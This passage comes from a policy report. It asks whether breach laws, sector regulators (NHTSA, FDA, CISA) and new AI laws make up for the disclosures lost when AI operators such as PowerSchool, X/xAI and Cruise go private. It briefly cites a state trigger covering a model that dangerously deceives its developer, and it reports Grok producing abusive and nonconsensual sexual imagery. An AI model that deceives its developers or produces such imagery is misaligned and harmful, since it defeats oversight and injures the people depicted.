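| 28 December 2024 | PowerSchool discovers the breach | Documented |
| 7 January 2025 | PowerSchool notifies its customers | Documented |
| 18 March 2026 | Judge Benitez lets most of the claims against Bain go forward | Documented |

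The purchase closed one day after the third quarter ended. PowerSchool's duty to report would normally have ended before that quarter's report was due in November. PowerSchool's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2024) announced the closing and described up to $3.2 billion of new loans, with Ares Capital Corporation as the lenders' agent. Ares Capital is a listed business development company, so school districts can still check its filings for the value of any PowerSchool loans it holds.

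### How news of the breach spread

PowerSchool notified its customers ten days after it discovered the breach. Two days later, Peetz Stephens could explain how the attackers got in, partly because a local news outlet in Georgia had published PowerSchool's letter to a school district. The attackers had used a compromised login to enter PowerSource, a customer support portal, and reached the student information system from there. PowerSchool had shut down the account, reset passwords and contacted law enforcement. It maintained that the breach had not affected its other products, including the AI assistant.

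The letter did not specify which data the attackers had taken. The stolen data included Social Security numbers, medical information, disability records and custody details. The number of people affected is still uncertain. Judge Benitez's order puts it at about 50 million, while The National Law Review gives 60 million students and 10 million teachers. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) reports that the breach exposed information from 4,700 school districts.

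A public listing would have changed the timing of PowerSchool's first announcement very little. PowerSchool discovered the breach on Saturday 28 December and notified customers on 7 January. If it had been listed and had judged the breach material on the day it was discovered, its Form 8-K would have been due on 3 January. If it had decided on 30 December, the deadline would have been 6 January, and if it had decided on 7 January, the form could have come a week after the customers' notices.

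SEC rules would also have required PowerSchool's annual report, due on 3 March 2025, to disclose whether the company had a process for overseeing cybersecurity risks from outside contractors. This matters because the plaintiffs blame a contractor's stolen login. The rule first applied to annual reports for 2023, so PowerSchool had to make this disclosure only once before it left the exchange.

| Information | If PowerSchool had stayed listed | What the public got instead | Delay after 28 December 2024 |
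|---|---|---|---|
| That a breach had occurred | Form 8-K, on 3 January at the earliest if filed at the deadline | Notices to customers on 7 January | 10 days |
| How the attackers got in | No detailed account required | A customer's letter in the press by 9 January | 12 days |
| How many people a state's residents included | Not required | Notices to state attorneys general from late January | About a month |
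| What the breach cost | Audited accounts by 3 March, if the cost was material | No public accounts | Still missing |
| That the criminals had kept the data | An update, if material | Extortion demands to school districts in May 2025 | Over four months |
| How PowerSchool oversaw its contractors | Annual report by 3 March | Allegations in a lawsuit, which the judge summarised in March 2026 | Almost 15 months |

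The row about the criminals keeping the data may have mattered most to families. In January, PowerSchool told customers it believed nobody would share the stolen data or make it public. Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re PowerSchool Holdings, Inc. and PowerSchool Group, LLC Customer Security Breach* (2026), written by lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, alleges that PowerSchool learned of the breach only when the criminals demanded a ransom, and that they did not delete the data after it paid them. The criminals went on to extort several districts. If PowerSchool had given the same reassurance in an SEC filing, it would have risked a suit by investors.

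### What state breach laws require

All 50 US states require organisations to tell people when someone obtains certain personal data about them without permission. California passed the first such law in 2002. The laws generally cover a name combined with something sensitive, such as a Social Security number, and many exempt encrypted data. They apply to both private and listed companies.

A company that holds data on someone else's behalf must usually notify the data's owner of a breach, and the owner must then notify the people affected. PowerSchool held records for schools, so it had to notify the districts first. Each district then had to find out whose records it had stored, sometimes going back years, or let PowerSchool send the notices.

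Many states require notice without unreasonable delay, while Texas allows up to 60 days to notify individuals and 30 days to notify its attorney general when a breach affects at least 250 residents. The Texas deadlines fell on 26 February and 27 January 2025, counting from the discovery. Several states, including California, Maine and Texas, publish information from these notices online, where a parent or reporter can find it without knowing who owns the company. A state notice typically counts only that state's residents, so a reader must add up many notices to estimate a national total.

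These laws worked fairly well for PowerSchool because the harm was a theft of personal data. If its AI assistant had given thousands of pupils dangerous advice, the breach laws would not have applied, and PowerSchool might have published nothing until its next regular report, even if it had been publicly listed. The breach is therefore a favourable case for the argument that other laws can replace securities filings.

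### The offshoring claims against Bain

The plaintiffs allege that Bain made PowerSchool cut costs as a condition of the deal. They say PowerSchool laid off at least 5 per cent of its workforce, including important IT staff in the United States, and moved security, engineering and IT work to contractors abroad. The criminals allegedly used the stolen login of an employee at one of these contractors, Movate. The plaintiffs also allege that PowerSchool did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password.

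Bain argued that any duty to protect the data belonged to PowerSchool alone, and that Bain could not be sued in California over events before it owned the company. The buyout agreement states that neither side controlled the other's operations before closing. But it also required Bain's consent for capital spending above $5 million, important supplier contracts and major changes to the workforce.

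On 18 March 2026, Judge Benitez issued four orders on suits by individuals and school districts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026). In the individuals' case against Bain, he let claims of negligence, unfair competition and unjust enrichment continue. He accepted that Bain could be liable if PowerSchool acted as its agent, if Bain took part directly, or if Bain aided PowerSchool's wrongdoing. He dismissed a claim that Bain had negligently trained or supervised staff, and another under California's consumer privacy law, because Bain is an investment firm that does not collect student data.

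The judge also allowed claims against PowerSchool for negligence, deceit and breach of medical confidentiality to proceed, and a week later he allowed several against Movate. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would support a claim. He has not found that Bain ordered the offshoring, or that offshoring caused the breach.

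The timing complicates the claim that private ownership hid the problem. By the plaintiffs' account, the offshoring began in January 2024, nine months before the buyout closed, and PowerSchool announced its plans early that year. A school could therefore have known about the offshoring while PowerSchool was still listed, but the buyout took away its chance to read later reports on how the arrangement was working.

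PowerSchool's old filings also helped the plaintiffs. Judge Benitez relied on its July 2024 proxy statement, which described the negotiations with Bain, when he decided that Bain could be sued in California. The buyout agreement was also on EDGAR, and the plaintiffs cite its consent rights as evidence of control. If a fund had bought PowerSchool from another private owner, neither document would normally have been public, and students might have found it much harder to connect the new owner to decisions about security.

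### From Twitter to SpaceX

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. Twitter's last annual report covered 2021, and its last quarterly report ran to June 2022. Musk's xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, which he also controls, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. All of these companies were private, so neither merger required a public filing like the ones PowerSchool made before its sale. SpaceX publicly filed its prospectus on 20 May 2026, almost 43 months after Twitter left the exchange (Garfinkle and Oreskovic, 2026, *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus, reveals revenue is up*).

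The prospectus disclosed some of the missing financial results. Because Musk controlled all three companies, SpaceX included the past results of X and xAI in its accounts. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, shows operating losses in the AI segment of $4.0 billion in 2023, $1.6 billion in 2024 and $6.4 billion in 2025. Had Twitter stayed listed, it would have had to publish its 2023 results by 29 February 2024, nearly 27 months before the prospectus appeared. SpaceX's figures combine X with xAI, so they do not show how X performed on its own.

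The accounts in the prospectus start in January 2023, and no public accounts cover the second half of 2022, when Musk took over, dismissed about half the staff and lost major advertisers.

The table compares the two documents on matters closer to safety, with examples of what outsiders supplied in between.

| Subject | Twitter's annual report for 2021 | SpaceX's prospectus | What regulators and the press supplied in between |
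|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Risks from harmful content, and an estimate that fewer than 5 per cent of daily users were false or spam accounts | A general description of automated filters, human review, user reports and age controls | Numbers of moderators in reports required by EU law |
| Staffing | More than 7,500 full-time employees | Warnings about turnover and recruitment in the AI business | Musk's statement in April 2023 that about 1,500 employees remained |
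| Investigations | An FTC inquiry into the use of phone numbers and email addresses for advertising, with $150 million set aside | Inquiries into sexual images, children's data and chatbots used as companions | A €120 million EU fine in December 2025, and investigations of Grok in several countries |
| Grok | Did not exist | Its "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, and the legal risks they create | Reports of abusive output, lawsuits and demands from officials |

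### Staffing and moderation while X was private

The press covered the layoffs at Twitter within hours, because the people who lost their jobs talked about them. A reliable count of the remaining staff took longer. If Twitter had still been listed, it would have given its headcount in an annual report due on 1 March 2023. Six weeks after that date, Musk told the BBC that the company had about 1,500 employees, in an interview where nobody checked the figure.

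Australia's online safety regulator used its legal powers to question X and published the answers in January 2024. They showed that X had cut its trust and safety staff by 30 per cent worldwide and the engineers working on safety by 80 per cent. Twitter's annual reports had not broken down its workforce this way. The EU's Digital Services Act also required X to publish, twice a year, how many moderators it had for each official EU language. The public therefore learned more about moderation staff through regulation while X was private than it had from Twitter's filings.

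SpaceX's description of content moderation is much less specific. It lists methods that nearly any large platform uses, so by the competitor test it provides almost no information. The passage doesn't give the number of moderators, removed posts or mistakes. The return to public reporting brought back financial accounts but not detailed information about moderation.

SpaceX's filing also left out some news about staff. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the SEC that SpaceX had not disclosed that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that the filing also omitted a post in which Musk described xAI as "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SpaceX did mention personnel changes in general terms. SOC owned no SpaceX shares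 and had already criticised the company's governance, so it was not neutral. Its complaint was mainly about whether xAI was still worth what SpaceX had paid, but a customer that relies on Grok could reasonably want to know who was left to maintain it.

### Grok before and after the prospectus

Grok launched in November 2023, so no company that ran it reported to the SEC for its first two and a half years. In early 2026, authorities around the world began investigating it after users made sexual images of real people without their consent. Law360's *Gibson Dunn Sullivan Cromwell Lead SpaceX XAI Merger* (2026) describes a January lawsuit by Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, over images of herself, and a demand from California's attorney general that xAI stop the creation of such images. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*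 (2026) reports that authorities in Canada, Britain, Brazil and France were also investigating by late April. Most of this was in the news before the prospectus appeared.

By then, Reuters had seen a draft of the prospectus in which SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations, according to The Jerusalem Post's version of the story. In the public filing in May, SpaceX also acknowledged that Grok's less restricted modes carried "heightened risks", including explicit content and potentially nonconsensual or exploitative imagery. This disclosure is more useful than a general warning about AI, because a school or employer could respond by blocking those modes. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, considers the filing one of the most significant looks so far at the legal problems of running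 a frontier AI platform.

SpaceX also disclosed an estimate of its litigation losses. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the reserve for possible litigation losses at over $500 million. In its first quarterly report, on 4 August, SpaceX recorded $354 million for probable losses that it could estimate, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The two figures may measure different things, and the quarterly report is the better source. Neither amount covers Grok's failures alone, since Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, lists privacy and patent disputes among the cases.

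If xAI had been listed throughout, some of this would have come out sooner, because its annual report for 2025 would have been due on 2 March 2026, 11 weeks before the prospectus. The images had already caused a scandal in January, before any regular report was due. Private ownership therefore delayed the company's own account of the problem by weeks or months, but did not keep the problem secret.

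### What the two cases leave open

Neither case shows what the company would have disclosed if it had stayed listed. PowerSchool might have judged the breach immaterial, or announced it through the voluntary part of Form 8-K, as many companies do. Its annual report might have contained only a general paragraph about overseeing contractors. The comparison above is between what the public learned and what the rules would have required.

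It is also hard to separate the effects of private ownership from those of the particular owner. Musk cut Twitter's staff and changed its moderation policies after buying it, but he might have done the same at a listed company he controlled. A different private owner might have kept publishing detailed moderation reports. At PowerSchool, the alleged cost-cutting began before the buyout closed, so even if offshoring were proven to be linked to the breach, that would not show that the end of public reporting contributed to the breach.

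Both companies were unusually visible. Millions of families had records in PowerSchool's systems, and journalists used Twitter for work every day. Dozens of law firms had a financial reason to investigate the breach, and regulators on several continents had a reason to question X. A vendor that supplies reading software to 40 school districts would attract far less attention. If its product failed after a buyout, the districts might hear only what the vendor chose to tell them. These two cases probably make the other sources of information look more informative than they would be for most AI operators.

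## Testing whether sector regulators fill the gap

State breach laws still applied to PowerSchool after its buyout because they impose activity-based duties, which depend on what a company does rather than who owns it. Many such duties come from sector regulators, public bodies that each oversee one sector, such as road vehicles, medical devices or insurance. If a sector regulator already publishes an AI operator's failures, the public may lose little safety information when the operator is bought out. Six questions help to judge whether a particular rule makes such failures public.

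1. Does the rule apply whoever owns the company? A duty tied to a stock market listing can end with a buyout, but a duty tied to making a medical device continues.
2. What triggers a report? A company has less room to stay silent if the trigger is something anyone can observe, such as an air bag going off.
3. How fast is the report due? Hospitals can stop using a faulty product within days of a warning, but not before it arrives.
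4. Does the public see the report? A confidential report helps the regulator, but a school choosing a supplier cannot read it.
5. Does anyone check the report? A company that reports on itself can leave out the worst part.
6. Does the rule cover the company's finances and control as well as accidents? A supplier that runs out of money can leave a hospital without support for software that has never failed.

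The table applies the questions to three federal reporting rules that cover AI operators.

| Question | Automated vehicle crashes | Harm from AI medical devices | Cyber incidents in critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any owner? | Yes, but only companies that the regulator has named | Yes, all manufacturers and importers, and hospitals that use the devices | Yes, in 16 sectors, once a final rule takes effect |
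| Trigger | A crash with the system on in the previous 30 seconds, if it caused certain kinds of harm | A death or serious injury linked to the device, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment |
| Deadline | 5 calendar days for serious crashes, and the 15th of the next month for some lesser ones | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment |
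| Public? | Yes, but companies can ask to withhold three fields | Yes, though many reports have gaps | No, only combined and anonymous findings |
| Checked? | Against police reports, news and complaints, with investigations in some cases | By inspections and follow-up questions, but not report by report | By demands for information and subpoenas |
| Finances and control? | No | No | No |

### Crashes of automated vehicles

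The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has collected these crash reports since 2021. Its current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and control speed together while a human driver stays responsible.

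A company must report once NHTSA has named it in the order and served it with a copy. The list includes private companies such as Nuro as well as Ford and General Motors, so a buyout does not end the duty. However, a new company that NHTSA has not yet named does not have to report, no matter how many cars it runs.

A crash counts as serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle has to be towed. The rule applies if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting it by having the system hand control to the driver at the last moment.

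Suppose a robotaxi knocks over a cyclist on Monday 1 June 2026 and its operator learns of the crash that day. The report is due on Saturday 6 June. If the robotaxi instead scrapes a parked car and does $1,500 of damage, the report is due by 15 July, but the same damage by a car using driver assistance doesn't have to be reported.

Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA says in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet this deadline, while the agency often took several days to follow up. It adds that most companies call the agency immediately about particularly noteworthy crashes.

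A company that hears of a qualifying crash from a lawsuit, a customer or a news story must report it, even if the company has not confirmed the facts.

This low threshold produces far more reports than the SEC's test of what matters to investors. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year from about 110 companies, including 445 updates to earlier reports (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). Allmendinger and colleagues found only 33 AI incidents reported in more than ten years of SEC filings.

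NHTSA publishes the crash data online and updates it monthly. A company can ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA tells companies to keep such requests narrow and does not promise to grant them.

Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla had blacked out the written account in 99.9 per cent of its driver-assistance crash reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, roughly 85 per cent of the industry's total. Lambert thinks Tesla's systems have probably driven more miles than any other carmaker's, so the high number of crashes does not prove that its systems are less safe.

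All five carmakers are publicly listed, so a listing doesn't make a company open about its crashes. Tesla has also treated some of its robotaxi reports differently. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a readable account from September 2026, in which a robotaxi hit a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and a passenger reported seeking medical care.

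Lambert's publication, Electrek, uses the fields that companies can't withhold, such as the city, month, vehicle and time of a crash, to match Tesla's reports to fatal accidents that local newspapers covered as ordinary crashes. This takes a lot of work for each crash, and it can't recover what Tesla wrote about the system's behaviour.

The data also omit how many miles each company's vehicles have driven. If one robotaxi company reports 100 crashes and another reports 10, readers cannot tell which has the safer cars. Commenters on the order asked NHTSA to collect mileage, but the agency refused because it designed the order to find defects, not to compare companies. It also refused to require near-miss reports or independent checks of each report, which it said would add to the burden and delay important information.

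NHTSA does investigate when reports suggest a pattern. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency began investigating Avride, a developer of self-driving cars, on 6 May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes. Some of the cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles. Avride replied that its cars were crashing less often per mile. In August it recalled 223 vehicles to update their software.

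The order lasts until April 2028. NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation, but until it does, this source of information depends on whether the agency renews the order.

### Harm from AI medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software that diagnoses disease. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) assigns reporting duties to manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use devices, so these duties do not depend on who owns the manufacturer. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a hospital must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. Doctors' offices do not have this duty.

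The scan-reading company might learn on 1 June that an update has made its software miss tumours at two hospitals. If the missed diagnoses may have contributed to serious injuries, the company would have to report them by 1 July. It would have only five working days if it found that it had to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A buyout does not change this duty, which applies even if the failure is too small to matter to investors.

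The weakness is that the company first has to find out about an error, and a missed tumour is much harder to notice than a crash. A patient whose tumour the software missed in June may not learn of it until the following year, and the hospital may blame the radiologist.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed in the system between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. The researchers say that fewer than five devices produced over 98 per cent of the reports, but in their table the four largest product types account for about 82 per cent. By either figure, most AI devices had few reports or none.

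Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the two products are unusually dangerous, because their makers may report more carefully. The FDA's data don't include how often hospitals use each device, so the researchers could not calculate failure rates.

Many reports also lacked basic facts, and the gaps were larger for AI devices than for medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI device reports | All device reports |
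|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the person reporting it was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The occupation of the person reporting it | 30% | 12.7% |

The labels can also be misleading. Two of the 943 reports recorded a death, both involving users of the glucose monitor. In one, the family said the death had nothing to do with the device, and in the other, nothing indicated that the device was involved. Some serious AI faults also don't fit easily into the FDA's categories. A model may become less accurate as a hospital's patients change, or work badly for one ethnic group, without any apparent malfunction on a particular day.

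More recent evidence supports this. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Only 52 had any reports in the FDA's database. The researchers also searched the safety notices that regulators in 18 European countries publish. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source. Some companies may have fixed a fault before it hurt anyone, and searches by device name can miss reports. Even so, a hospital should not treat an empty search result as evidence that a device is safe.

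The European notices covered 25 devices that had no reports in the American database, so an American hospital can learn something by searching both. The search will be slow, however. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* found that each database used different terms and that the naming system had no codes for AI.

The FDA is trying to make its data easier to search. In March 2026 it launched a public system for harm reports on all the products it regulates, and it planned to move device reports into the system in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains that the new system does not change what companies must submit, so better search tools will not fill in missing dates or places. More than half of the devices in Ren and colleagues' study also qualified for a scheme that lets manufacturers group certain malfunctions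 into summaries.

The reporting rules apply only to products that count as medical devices. Software that drafts a doctor's notes or schedules operations usually does not count as one, even though its errors can hurt patients.

### Cyber incidents in critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022, but companies do not have to report incidents until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) writes the detailed rule. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that Congress wanted the final rule by autumn 2025. CISA first postponed it to May 2026, according to Inside Privacy, and then to September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

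CISA had not issued the rule by 4 September 2026, when *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) described its progress. The duty was therefore not yet in force, more than four years after the law passed. Readers who want to rely on the rule will need to check whether CISA has since published it and when companies must comply.

Under CISA's 2024 proposal, most larger companies in 16 sectors would have to report, along with smaller ones in sensitive roles. The sectors include health care, energy, transport and information technology. Private and listed companies would have the same duties.

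The rule's 72-hour deadline would be shorter than the SEC's four business days and would not depend on whether an incident was material to investors. But Congress exempted the reports from freedom of information requests. If the rule had been in force and had covered PowerSchool, CISA could have received a report around 31 December 2024, while school districts would still have waited for PowerSchool's notice on 7 January.

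A confidential report to CISA can help the government warn other possible targets, but it would not replace the public filings that the banks want the SEC to end. Like the SEC's item, CISA's rule would not cover a faulty update that the company itself released.

### What Cruise left out of its crash reports

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. It stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

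Cruise had to send NHTSA a report within one day and another after ten days. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement that the two sides signed in September 2024, gives the sequence:

| Date | What Cruise gave NHTSA | Did it include the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | A video of the whole crash | Yes |
| 3 October, later that day | The one-day report | No |
| 11 October | The ten-day report | No |
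| 3 November | An updated report | Yes |

NHTSA therefore had the evidence on the first day, but Cruise's written reports left out the dragging for a month. In the announcement that SFist (2024) quotes, NHTSA said it found the omission after viewing video it had requested. The agency asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown state officials the full video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had probably stopped some officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging.

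California took away Cruise's permit to carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024). Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. California's utilities regulator had already fined it $112,500 for giving incomplete information, according to EVmagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors’ Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations*. Losing the permit did far more damage to the business than the two fines, which together came to less than a day's losses. Cruise was losing more than $2 billion a year at the time.

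As written, the crash reporting order did well on the first four questions because it applied to Cruise, the trigger was clear, the deadline was one day and the public could read the reports. But it depended on someone checking the reports, which NHTSA could do because it had asked for a video. An AI system that screens patients or grades pupils seldom leaves such simple evidence of what went wrong.

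General Motors, a listed company, owned most of Cruise, but that did not prevent the omission either. The facts about this crash came out through the video and the regulators' questions.

The settlement required Cruise to send NHTSA much more information than the standing order does. For two years, Cruise had to report regularly on where and how far its cars drove, significant software updates, traffic violations, and the tests and thresholds it used to decide whether the cars were safe. A city deciding whether to welcome robotaxis would find this more useful than a list of crashes. But Cruise had to send the reports to NHTSA, not publish them, and the requirement came only after it had broken the rules. Cruise also had to review its past reports, and it added missing details to four of them, which all covered low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

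### Steward's missing accounts

The next two cases, Steward Health Care and ALLETE, concern ownership and oversight, not AI. They are useful because hospitals and electricity are among the few industries where regulators routinely ask about a company's finances as well as its accidents.

Steward ran hospitals in Massachusetts and several other states. Cerberus, a private equity firm, set it up in 2010 and gave up its ownership about ten years later. Steward's shares never traded on an exchange, so Massachusetts could not rely on SEC filings. The state itself required every hospital system to submit detailed financial statements each year, including audited accounts for the whole group.

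State officials cited by WBUR (2024) said Steward stopped complying almost a decade before its collapse. Brookings (2026) dates the first fines to September 2014. Steward argued that the state was demanding confidential details about a private company and releasing them to journalists as public records. It sued the state's health data agency in 2017. In 2023 a judge ruled that Steward had to hand over the information. Steward appealed, and the case was still going on in February 2024, with briefs due within weeks (GBH, 2024).

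That month, in a letter published by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, Governor Maura Healey accused Steward of disobeying the court's order. She wrote that its refusals had deprived officials and communities of a clear view of its financial stability and a chance to protect patients' access to care. Steward disputed this, telling NBC10 Boston that it had supplied audited accounts up to 2021 and would send the 2022 accounts when the audit was finished.

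In Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Center for Health Information and Analysis*, the data agency told state auditors that the rule let it demand a copy of a completed audit but not make a hospital carry one out. A company in trouble could therefore delay its audit and have nothing to hand over. A listed company that did the same would miss an SEC deadline, and investors would notice within days.

The fines were also small. State law then capped them at $1,000 a week and $50,000 a year, so Steward, which had billions of dollars in revenue, could have owed at most $500,000 over ten years. Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. Two of its Massachusetts hospitals closed that August, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which campaigns against the industry's practices.

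It is less certain that the accounts would have saved the hospitals. If Steward did supply its accounts up to 2021, officials had some warning, and seeing the losses would not have given officials the money to cover them. Outsiders could also learn about Steward from Medical Properties Trust, a listed company that owned many of its hospital buildings and announced in January 2024 that Steward was about $50 million behind on its rent. As with loans to private companies, a listed landlord's disclosures can reveal trouble at a tenant that publishes nothing.

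Massachusetts changed its law in January 2025. Hospital groups that fail to submit required information now face fines of up to $25,000 a week. At that rate, a group would reach the old annual limit in two weeks. Hospital groups must also report more about their large investors, their management companies and the property trusts that own their buildings. The state now reviews more private equity deals, and investors can be liable if they know about false claims for public money and do not report them. These changes address the sixth question directly, but only for health care providers, and the law doesn't require a company that sells AI software to those hospitals to file accounts.

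### Conditions on the sale of ALLETE

ALLETE owns Minnesota Power, which supplies electricity in northern Minnesota, and a smaller utility in Wisconsin. Its shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange until CPP Investments, a Canadian pension investor, and Global Infrastructure Partners, a fund manager owned by BlackRock, agreed to buy the company. They offered $67 a share, or $6.2 billion including debt, according to ALLETE.

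The sale needed approval from the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission. Opponents argued that the public would lose the reports ALLETE filed with the SEC. ALLETE argued that the deal would bring in long-term capital and reduce the company's exposure to volatile public markets, according to Bloomberg Government's *BlackRock’s GIP Wins Approval of $6 Billion Allete Deal* (2025). A state administrative law judge recommended rejecting the sale, but the commissioners approved it unanimously on 3 October 2025, with conditions. The commission issued its written order in December, and ALLETE (2025) expected to complete the sale around 15 December.

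The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission lists "expanded reporting and transparency" among its conditions for approving the buyout of ALLETE. It also required a board with a majority of independent directors and some representation for Minnesota. The commission's summary does not specify whether ALLETE must publish anything like its old annual reports or announcements of significant events. The decision shows that a regulator can demand more openness in return for approving a buyout, but it does not show that the commission replaced the disclosures the SEC had required.

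ALLETE's customers also started with more protection than most. Large electric utilities must file detailed annual accounts with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which publishes them, whether or not the companies' shares are listed. These filings cover debt, officers' pay and who controls the company. State regulators also collect financial information to set electricity prices.

NHTSA and the FDA have much less influence over a change of owner because the sale of a robotaxi company or a device maker doesn't need their approval. They therefore can't make the sale conditional on the buyer agreeing to publish more. Approval conditions also work only if they are enforced. When Steward took over Quincy Medical Center, it accepted a requirement to keep the hospital open for a set period, but Brookings reports that it closed the hospital early, in December 2014.

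### How the rules compare with the sorted list

The table compares sector rules with securities filings on the main items from the sorted list. It applies only to products that a sector regulator oversees.

| Item | Better public source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A failure, recall or withdrawal | Sector rule | Covers individual events, including those too small to matter to investors |
| A safety investigation | Usually the sector regulator | NHTSA publishes its investigations of defects, and the FDA its warning letters |
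| A limit of the system | Depends on the sector | The FDA publishes what it authorised a device to do, while a vehicle company may withhold whether a car was outside its intended conditions |
| A serious cyber incident | Securities filing | Reports to CISA would be confidential |
| A change in safety testing | Neither is reliable | Few rules require it, apart from special settlements such as Cruise's |
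| A director's disagreement about how the company is run | Securities filing | The three incident rules do not ask for it |
| Cash, debt and spending commitments | Securities filing, except in industries such as utilities and hospitals | Most safety regulators do not collect accounts |
| Dependence on another company's AI model | Securities filing | An incident report may not name the supplier |
| Executive departures, bonuses and board oversight | Securities filing | Most sector rules cover products and events, not management |

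Sector rules are therefore strongest on information directly useful for safety, while securities filings are strongest on a company's resources and incentives. After a buyout, a robotaxi company would still have to report crashes, and the public would mainly lose early signs of financial trouble or of pressure to expand before the cars are ready. The scan-reading company would also still have to report harm, but because the FDA's data has gaps, a hospital would have less information to rely on.

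Many AI operators have no sector regulator that collects reports of their failures. No federal agency requires a company that sells AI tutoring software to report when it gives pupils bad advice, and the same is true of most software that ranks job applicants. Hospitals, schools and banks can use a general-purpose model without its developer having to report to any of their regulators, unless a law aimed at AI developers applies. SEC filings may be the only regular public reports these companies must file, even if they contain little about safety. Someone reviewing a buyout should therefore ask the company for the last incident report it had to file. If it has never had to file one, the reviewer should start by assuming that no sector rule will replace the information the public loses in the buyout.

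## Testing whether AI laws fill the gap for frontier developers

Sector rules seldom apply to a company like OpenAI, but newer laws cover it as a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The table applies the six questions to each law and lists its maximum penalty.

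| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any owner? | Yes, with full duties above 10^26 training calculations and $500 million of revenue | Yes, with the same thresholds | Yes, above 10^25 training calculations, whatever the revenue |
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm of certain kinds, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights |
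| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Without undue delay, which a voluntary code sets at 2 to 15 days |
| Public? | Safety frameworks and model reports are, but incident reports are not | The same | A summary of the training data is, but incident reports are not |
| Checked? | No routine audits | No routine audits | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models |
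| Finances and control? | No | Only the names of large owners | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Which companies the state laws cover

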